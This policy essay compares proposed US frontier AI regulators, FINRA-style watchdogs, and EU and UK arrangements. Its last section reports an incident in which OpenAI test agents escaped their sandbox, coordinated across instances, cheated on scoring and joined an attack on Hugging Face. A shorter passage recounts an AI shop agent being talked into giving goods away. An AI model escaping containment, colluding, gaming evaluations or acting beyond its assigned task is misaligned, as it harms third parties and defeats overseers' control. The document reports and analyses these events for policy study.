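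In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office describes a system in which CAISI would license independent verification organizations, private auditors that check a developer's safety practices. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. CAISI would also get a permanent legal basis and could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

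Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, stresses that the draft would not let any federal agency veto a release. But an attorney general could ask a court to block one. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models, and many critics objected to this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

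Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It is based on the draft, but would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

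Trahan revised the bill in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Two stronger proposals appeared within weeks. Jacobs, Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Schiff's MONITOR Act followed on December 3, the date of a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills and rates SAFE the strongest.

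The table sets the designs side by side. A dash marks a point outside the comparison.

| Bill | Host and head | Who tests or assesses | Power to block a model | State law | Start date and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill, December 2024 (lapsed) | Commerce; an under secretary whom the Senate confirms | The new office | Yes, before release | – | – |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy; a programme under the Secretary | Energy Department | No release unless the developer meets the programme's obligations | – | Plan for permanent oversight within 360 days |
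| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Commerce; a CAISI director whom the Secretary appoints | Independent verification organizations | None for CAISI; attorneys general can go to court | Overrides laws aimed at model development, for three years | Authorises $100 million a year for 2027–2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce; an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints | Independent verification organizations | Secretary's emergency orders, for 45 or 90 days | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Main rules within 180 days; developers' safety frameworks after a year; authorises no money |
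| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Commerce; a new regulator | Independent verification organizations | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | Commerce; CAISI and the Secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, by the Secretary | Keeps stronger state laws | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Commerce; a new regulator | Independent verification organizations | Yes; no release without approval | Keeps stronger state laws | – |

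Congress has moved quickly on the power to block a model. The June draft left that power to the courts, and the July bill allowed temporary orders in an emergency. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval for every release the act covers. A regulator short of staff would therefore delay models under MONITOR but let them through under the July bill, because a developer could release a model unless the Secretary found an imminent danger in time.

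SAFE differs most from the others in who does the testing. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology had suggested a similar approach for such a small group of developers, but it needs many more skilled officials than a system of private auditors. The institute warns that such a rule constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

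SAFE would also give CAISI power over how developers build their models. CAISI could require them to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No sector regulator could do anything similar, because this research may happen entirely within one company before there is a product. The bill would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to others.

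The sponsors' statements support much of this comparison. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes civil penalties, emergency authority against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and a federal "floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. Maloy likewise wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Beyer, however, says the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so its details may change. The 18-month wait ought to change, given how much AI changed in the 18 months before the draft.

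None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who sponsor most of the stronger proposals, will control the next Congress, but they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Other proposed designs include Anthropic's draft bill and plans for an industry-funded body that would regulate its own members under government supervision.

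### Whether an office in the Commerce Department counts

Sunstein imagines a separate commission, whereas most of these bills would create or strengthen an office in the Commerce Department. Such an office would still be a dedicated regulator if it had binding powers and AI as its main task. The FDA and the OCC are both regulators, even though the FDA is part of a department and the OCC is part of the Treasury.

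Romney's office and MONITOR's regulator easily meet that test. SAFE would turn CAISI into a dedicated regulator by giving it binding powers. The Great American AI Act draft is a borderline case because CAISI could grant and revoke auditors' licences, but attorneys general would enforce developers' duties and CAISI's AI security guidelines would be voluntary. Zweifel-Keegan therefore says the draft would create no new agency "per se".

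The Hawley-Blumenthal programme has binding requirements, but it is more like a trial run for a regulator. The July FRONTIER Act meets the test, because its Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could write rules that bind developers. The bill is awkward for the White House, because the administration's March framework opposed any new rulemaking body for AI and the bill's lead sponsor, Obernolte, belongs to the president's party. But the administration's position had begun to shift by July. Zweifel-Keegan notes that President Trump signed an executive order in the week the June draft came out, and that the order pointed towards more oversight of the most powerful models.

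The choice of department still matters. Under both SAFE and the July bill, the decision to block a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who has many other duties, including helping American companies sell abroad. If officials spent months studying a model and recommended blocking it, the Secretary could overrule them and might have good commercial reasons to do so. Sunstein's commissioners would make the decision themselves.

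### The missing office in the July FRONTIER Act

A bill can also give a regulator duties without giving it the means to carry them out. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, which gives the title and provides for the Secretary of Commerce to appoint the holder. The bill has no section setting up an office, authorises no money and grants no special hiring powers. It does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already has staff who test models.

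The Under Secretary's duties are heavy by comparison. Within 180 days, the official would have to issue rules on what developers' safety frameworks must contain, how to license verification organizations, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties, though agencies often take more than a year to make a single rule. The official would then have to handle licences, incident reports and the unredacted versions of documents that developers publish with redactions.

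If the rules were late, the large developers would still have to write and publish their frameworks within a year of the bill becoming law, without knowing the government's minimum requirements. Verification organizations could not start their checks on time because none could get a licence.

The June draft avoided these omissions by giving CAISI its own section, an authorisation of $100 million a year, special hiring authority and the right to charge fees. Obernolte and Trahan seem to have left out these resources when they moved the job from CAISI to a new official.

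The appointment is also unusual, because the president nominates the other under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them. The Constitution lets Congress give a department head the power to appoint lower-ranking officers, so the arrangement is probably lawful. But the person who writes the country's rules for frontier AI would take office before senators had any chance to question them.

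The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold. The Under Secretary would have to take such advances into account when setting the threshold, but could not respond to them by extending the law to smaller models.

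The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds the bill unusually promising and approves of the way it generally leaves the deployment and use of AI to the states. The missing funding may also matter less than it seems. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend, so even CAISI's $100 million would have depended on a later spending law, and the Secretary could perhaps lend the new official some of CAISI's staff. But nothing in the July text would prevent a Secretary who disliked the law from leaving the Under Secretary with only a handful of assistants.

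## The case for splitting the work between a central body and the sectors

The third position is to have a central body oversee models and sector regulators oversee their uses, with each required to tell the other what it learns. It builds on what both sides largely concede, since few people who want a dedicated regulator expect it to inspect every bank and hospital that uses AI, and few defenders of sector regulators think a railway inspector can test a frontier model.

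In the case of the bank that decides loans with a general-purpose model, the central body would test the model before release and might find that the reasons it gives for a decision often differ from the facts that influenced it. An OCC examiner who had read that finding would know to check the bank's rejection letters. If the examiner then noticed that the model misread the payslips of people with two jobs, the OCC could make the bank correct its decisions and could report the fault to the central body. The central body could press the developer for a fix and warn other agencies that regulate companies checking incomes in the same way. Today an examiner would have to discover both faults from the bank's results. A dedicated regulator that dealt only with developers would probably never see the payslips that revealed the second fault.

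This arrangement works only if officials send the reports. An agency gains little by passing on bad news, especially news a company gave it in confidence, so the law would have to require reporting.

### How strong the central body should be

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, recommended a fairly mild version of this split in its "AI Accountability Policy Report" of March 2024. It thought the federal government needed some capacity that cut across the sectors. Officials would keep national registers of high-risk AI deployments, of accidents and of audits. They would also represent the agencies' needs when others wrote standards for auditing AI, and would evaluate or certify systems where necessary. Congress has not acted on the recommendation.

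The location of such a body affects what it can do. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, compares three possibilities. A standalone agency would build up expertise and could handle matters that fall between departments, but it would be slow and costly to set up and might take decisions away from people who know the sectors. An office inside an existing department would be cheaper but would adopt that department's outlook. An office in the White House would be neutral among the agencies, but it could not regulate anyone directly and would have limited influence over independent agencies. That influence has probably grown since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners without stating a cause.

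The second and third positions overlap, because a central body with binding power over developers is also a dedicated regulator. Sunstein's commission could fit either, depending on what Congress left to the sector regulators. Supporters of the third position differ mainly in that they care as much about the links between agencies as about the new body. Some of them would settle for a central technical body, like CAISI, that tests and advises but cannot issue orders. Such a body would be quicker to set up but much weaker. If the developer refused to fix the payslip fault, it could only publish its findings.

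### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, leading developers and part of the Trump administration briefly supported a central body for frontier models. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It could screen the most advanced models and, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

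Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms. It writes rules for the firms, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. Models would count as frontier based on a set of benchmarks. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that startups and universities with lesser models would not have to take part. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United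 States.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator under the SEC. Bloomberg traced the plan to complaints about the government's improvised handling of new models. In June the administration had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded or what the SEC would do.

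The SEC would have been an odd supervisor for AI safety. It was probably chosen for legal reasons, since Fortune (2026) calls it the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate work to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. However, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees the National Futures Association under a comparable law. Both laws are about financial firms. Congress generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but no statute requires AI developers to join a self-regulatory organization. The voluntary stage Hassabis proposed could therefore have gone ahead without Congress, but the compulsory stage would almost certainly have needed legislation.

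Even with a statute, the watchdog would probably need a government agency to confirm its decision before it could keep a model off the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, also a private body, from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), whose authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the FINRA form potentially reasonable but identifies problems that FINRA never had. Testing a frontier model might reveal how to attack a power grid, while examining brokers has never produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would also be a prime target for spies. Developers now grant evaluators access one release at a time,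 under confidentiality agreements, so an independent body without guaranteed access could examine only what they chose to show it. The paper recommends that AI companies fund none of the work of defining what "safe" means, though they could fund shared testing equipment. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, takes a stricter position based on the history of finance, accepting a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but not as a substitute for public oversight.

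The administration drafted an executive order, which circulated internally and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Li (2026), summarising later reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

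OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the advice, and OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it around the turn of the year, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody had said how it would enforce them. Li adds that the planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, and that they did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open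 models.

Without a supervising agency, this body would lack much of what gives FINRA its force. It could not make Meta join, and it would have no legal duty to tell the OCC about a fault that affected banks.

### The European Union's division of powers

The EU has gone further than the United States in writing a split into law. Under the AI Act, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents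 and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, meaning the products that companies build with models. The strictest of these rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit. A member state can give the work to regulators that already oversee the sector. The division currently looks like this:

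| What needs supervising | Who normally does it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that another company builds on the model | National market surveillance authority |
| A bank's system for deciding personal loans | National financial supervisor |

The act also lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about a model when it cannot get that information itself and so cannot finish investigating a high-risk system built on the model. The AI Office can force the developer to hand the information over, and must send the authority whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. An OCC examiner has no comparable way to get information from a developer.

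Banks were an early source of conflict. *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, which Risk.net published soon after negotiators agreed the act, reports fears of a turf war between the new AI authorities and the European Central Bank (ECB), which already oversaw how banks managed their models. The final text eased the conflict by making national financial supervisors the default AI authority for banks' high-risk systems. Two authorities may still examine the same loan system, the ECB for its effect on the bank's soundness and the national supervisor for its effect on applicants, but the national supervisor must pass on anything that matters to the ECB's own supervision.

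In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2, 2027 and others until August 2, 2028. It also strengthened the AI Office's authority over AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as banking, policing and border control. A company like OpenAI therefore deals mainly with one authority for both its model and its chatbot, when it might have faced one in Brussels and another in each of 27 countries.

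The 30-day procedure is largely untested because the duties it would help to enforce have been delayed and do not yet apply. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2, 2026, and four months is too short to judge its enforcement fairly. Its first fine under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, came in December 2025, two years after it opened the case against the social network X. It used the same law again in January 2026, when it opened an investigation after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people on X. National enforcement of the AI Act also started slowly, because many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

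AI agents make this division even harder to maintain. The act assumes that a system has clear limits when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can assign each duty to a specific company. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents upset all of these assumptions. The paper describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Staff talked Claude into steep discounts, and it offered to deliver goods in person. A later version at the Wall Street Journal gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000.

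The sums were trivial, but an agent that managed a real shop's money could raise the same question: did the fault lie in the model, the instructions or the shop's controls? The AI Office would be responsible for faults in the model, and a national authority probably for the rest. Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents complicate this division of authority and may delay intervention. They also doubt that governments are paying for the expertise the job requires. The Omnibus helps when one company makes both the model and the agent, but less when another company builds the agent. An agent also may not count as high-risk.

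### The United Kingdom's sector regulators and its AI Security Institute

Britain chose a much milder split. In a 2023 white paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", the government decided against a new regulator and asked existing ones to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own fields. Regulators had no legal duty to follow the principles. In November 2023 the government set up a central technical body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), inside the department for science and technology. The institute tests frontier models and publishes research, but it cannot order changes and needs developers' agreement to access unreleased models.

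The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not passed them into law. Sector regulators therefore still oversee how AI is used, and the institute, one of the largest government teams of its kind, still cannot stop a model's release.

The Grok case also tested this arrangement. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the data protection regulator soon opened its own into X and xAI. Neither investigation required a new agency. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate service, because the act did not cover every kind of chatbot. Ofcom's authority therefore depended on where the user had typed the request, even though the same model was making the same sort of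 image. Ministers promised to extend the act.

British financial regulators may be able to avoid the problem that limits the OCC. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical supplier to the financial sector, and the regulators can then make rules for the services it provides to banks. A model developer could qualify. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee criticised the government for not having designated any company.

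### What overlap and mergers do to agencies

Divided oversight is common well beyond AI, and scholars have long disagreed about whether it is a flaw. The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969), using an argument from engineering. If an inspector misses a dangerous fault one time in ten, adding a second inspector with the same miss rate cuts the chance that both miss it to one in a hundred, provided their errors are independent. If each of *n* independent checks fails with probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail is *pⁿ*.

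This argument depends on the two checks being independent. If the central body and the OCC relied on the same benchmark, they would tend to miss the same faults, and the second check would add little.

Michael Ting's "A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy" (2003) adds a difficulty that engineers don't have, which is that agencies can leave work to each other. In Ting's mathematical model, a second agency is useful when neither agency shares the goals of the politicians who assigned the task. It is less useful if even one largely shares them, because each agency may then leave the effort to the other, and two agencies can achieve less than one. A central body that cared about loan discrimination might not look very hard for it if it assumed that the OCC was looking. This is a reason to give each agency its own tasks, with overlap only where missing a fault would be very harmful.

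Lawyers usually ask how to make agencies cooperate. "Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space" (2012), by Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, surveys the tools for doing so, including duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules and direction from the White House. In one of its main examples, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates greenhouse gases from vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates fuel economy, under different statutes. In 2010 the two agencies issued standards together so that a manufacturer could satisfy both with one fleet. Freeman and Rossi generally think coordination is a better first remedy than merger because it keeps the knowledge that each agency has built up. However, most written agreements between agencies are unenforceable, and the car standards had strong backing from the White House, without which the two agencies might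 have acted separately.

"Regulatory Fragmentation" (2025), by the finance scholars Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova, is the best measurement of how divided oversight affects companies. The paper uses software to sort the full text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, into topics. It counts a topic as more fragmented the more widely agencies share it, and uses companies' annual reports to estimate which topics matter to each company. Companies more exposed to fragmented topics had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. In industries with more exposure, small companies were more likely to leave and new ones were less likely to enter.

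Conflicting requirements harmed companies more than duplicated ones did. This somewhat supports the third position, since a central body could write common definitions and basic tests for the bank regulators and the FDA to share. But common tests also make checks less independent, so some of what companies saved would come from weakening Landau's safeguard. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured the burden on companies, so their results cannot show how much harm the overlapping agencies prevented.

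Merging agencies is the obvious alternative, and the Department of Homeland Security is the usual example of the risks. Congress created it by combining 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. "Crisis Bureaucracy" (2006), by Dara Kay Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, found that agencies received new security duties without matching budgets. This forced them to take resources from their older work, which for the Coast Guard included rescuing sailors and dealing with oil spills. The paper argues that President George W. Bush supported such a large department partly because it would weaken domestic programmes he did not favour, and that the merger probably damaged security as well.

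Bush's motives are hard to prove, but the same thing could happen without them. If Congress moved the FDA's reviewers of AI devices into an agency whose leaders worried mainly about cyberattacks, patients could easily become a lower priority. The comparison supports leaving the sector regulators intact, as both the first and third positions would, but it is much less informative about a small new body that takes no staff or duties from the FDA.

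### Where a model ends and its use begins

Critics can object that a split would only replace one boundary dispute with another. Agencies that may now argue about whether a tool belongs to medicine or consumer protection would argue about whether a fault lies in the model or in how it is used. Developers and the companies that build on their models could blame each other, and each regulator could wait for the other to act.

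The European experience gives this objection some weight. Lawmakers had to revise who supervises a chatbot before most of the act's rules on high-risk systems had taken effect. They also had to decide when a company that changes a model becomes responsible for it as a developer. Under the rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company becomes responsible if the change takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. This test is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

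Supporters can reply that every arrangement has boundaries. A sectoral system has them between every pair of sectors. A single AI agency would have to decide which products contained enough AI to fall under its authority, and its experts on models could still disagree with its experts on medicine. A split has one especially difficult boundary, and Congress can write rules for it in advance. Congress could make the sector regulator responsible for harm to that sector's customers, whatever the cause, and the central body responsible for any fault that appears in more than one sector. Where responsibility was unclear, whichever agency heard of the problem first would have to act until the other formally took over.

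Such rules would sometimes put two agencies on the same case. Given the costs that Kalmenovitz and colleagues found, this overlap would be hard to justify for a badly worded rejection letter, but much easier to justify for a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers. There, a few weeks of duplicated work would do far less harm than a gap in oversight.

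## Whether a model's risks can be regulated through its uses

Defenders of sector regulators think that agencies can control the dangers of AI by controlling what people do with it. If that is true of nearly all the dangers, a regulator for models would have little to add. It is probably true of some kinds of risk and not others, so four kinds need separate treatment, starting with the one that suits sector regulators best:

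- harm that depends on the setting, such as a wrong medical answer;
- a flaw in one model that appears in many sectors at once;
- a capability that belongs to no sector, such as help with cyberattacks;
- harm during training or testing, before any product exists.

### How general-purpose models differ from task-specific systems

Wang and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2025, identify four differences that matter to a regulator.

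| | Task-specific system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Usually helps someone make a decision, so tools for hiring, credit and screening tenants raise similar concerns | Anything from children's stories to computer code, with different concerns for each |
| Testing | Examiners compare its results with known outcomes | Evaluators test broad abilities, which may not predict performance in a particular job |
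| Law | Mainly discrimination, privacy and due process | Also copyright, libel, fraud and weapons control, each with its own experts |
| Supply chain | The developer knows the final use and often works with the customer | The developer cannot foresee many uses, and other companies may alter the model |

The difference in purpose makes it harder to regulate models directly. Lawmakers can write one set of rules for all the tools that help make decisions about people, because those tools raise much the same concerns. A rule for a general-purpose model has to rely on what its many uses have in common, which is mostly technical, such as the amount of computing used in training. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A computing threshold could miss a model that took little computing to train but is used to spread misinformation, and catch a large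 one used to predict the climate.

Companies can also design around a technical rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

The supply chain makes it harder to hold developers responsible after harm occurs. Courts usually limit liability to harm a company could have foreseen, which is one reason telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by phone.

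So generality is a problem for a regulator of models as well as for sector regulators. But the complaint about shallow rules applies mainly to laws that do little beyond setting a threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses its threshold only to select which developers it covers, and their duties concern specific catastrophic risks. Even if computing power is a poor measure of danger, it can be a workable way to pick out a few companies for closer inspection.

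### Harm that depends on the setting

Suppose a chatbot correctly states the usual maximum dose of a painkiller, which is safe for most adults but could seriously harm someone with liver disease. A hospital pharmacist with the patient's record would probably notice the problem, but a person given the same answer at home might not know that the disease mattered.

Wang and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for the mistake of evaluating a technology without the people and institutions around it. They think this mistake is largely unavoidable when someone tests a general-purpose model by itself. Such a test can usefully show that one model gets more medical questions wrong than another, but it can't show whether a busy doctor will check the answers. A health regulator can investigate whether doctors check them and make a hospital change its procedures.

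Regulating a model through its uses works less well when patients use it at home, without a hospital as intermediary. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harms that included dangerous medical advice to adults. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. An agency could still assess the chatbot in this setting by looking at who uses it, what they ask and what warnings they see. But it would have to regulate the developer, which in this case also sells the product.

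### A flaw that appears in many sectors at once

Many companies now rely on a few developers for their models, so one fault can spread widely. Wang and colleagues document this dependence but not how often a shared fault has harmed people in several sectors, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

Sector regulators could find such a fault hard to recognise. Suppose a model misreads a figure in one of every 5,000 documents, and ten regulators each check 1,000 documents a year. If the errors are independent and occur at rate *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* documents is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Each regulator therefore has about an 18 percent chance of seeing the error at least once in a year, but only about a 2 percent chance of seeing it at least twice, which is probably the minimum needed to suspect a pattern. If the regulators pooled their 10,000 documents, the chance of seeing it at least twice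 would rise to about 59 percent.

Real errors are rarely spread so evenly across uses. A fault that affected only payslips would be easier for a bank examiner to find and might never appear in a hospital. Whether a fault is widespread or confined to one use, the regulators need to share what they find, which they could do without a new regulator.

Correcting the fault is harder. A bank supervisor can tell banks to stop using the model or to check its outputs, but only the developer can repair it for everyone. The developer often has a commercial reason to do so, because customers may otherwise leave. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as loan applicants whom a bank wrongly rejects. Wang and colleagues also note that the few large developers have great market power, so even a bank that wanted a repair might struggle to get one. A regulator with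 authority over the developer could order the repair.

### A capability that belongs to no sector

A health regulator has authority over hospitals but not over the criminals who attack their computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University nevertheless argue against relying mainly on controls on models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the primary defences belong downstream, where someone would use a model to do harm.

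Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee with a fake email. The attacker might use AI to read social media profiles, choose a target and write a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the purpose is marketing or fraud. A developer that trained its model to refuse all such requests would turn away many honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on email filters, safer browsers and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access. They would also screen purchases of the materials needed to make biological weapons.

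Narayanan and Kapoor defended this view again in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, citing the response to internet worms. When worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at patching them. Some freely available tools found flaws far faster than any person could, and defenders made good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that limits on the leading models would last, because open models, which anyone can download, are only months behind.

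A July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives their argument some support. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because it could not use the leading OpenAI and Anthropic ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release to hinder attackers, and the restriction also hindered Hugging Face's defense.

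But the phishing example favours Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because writing an email is an ordinary task. Evaluators don't need to know a future user's intentions to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. If it can, hospitals and software companies would benefit from an early warning.

Downstream defence also depends on how well potential victims can protect themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the patient coordination needed to help them. Sector regulators could require banks and hospitals to improve their security, but many small businesses have no regulator that checks theirs.

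The two positions partly overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They object to lasting limits on who can have a capability, because a government could enforce those limits only by restricting open models and perhaps research. A regulator with the power to delay a release for a few weeks would not need those restrictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry that demands for more power would follow.

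### Harm before there is a product

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test environment was meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out what they could do. Agents running on the models got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model for internal use only.

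METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with help from a Redwood Research employee, and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

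The evidence has limits. METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on what it calls "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the removals marked in the report. METR also acknowledges that its drafting was affected by a worry that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

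No regulator that oversees only how models are used could have prevented this. A law that only required approval before release would also have missed it, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model. The relevant rules would cover how a developer isolates and monitors its tests, and how it stops them when something goes wrong. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

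Testing each model by itself might not have revealed the danger either, since METR found that the agents did things together that they could not have done alone. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that rules for a single model or system will probably miss risks that arise once agents are operating. An inspector of developers would need to examine the whole experiment.

Downstream defences did help. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But by then the agents had obtained some private data.

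The incident is harder to reconcile with another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They consider it a speculative risk that an AI system could cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, which is known as catastrophic misalignment. They argue that a badly behaved system would fail in less important work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips instead of buying them would be shut down and redesigned. OpenAI did lock away the research model, but only after the failed test had harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in was no catastrophe, but their safeguard still depends on developers being able to contain a system while they test it.

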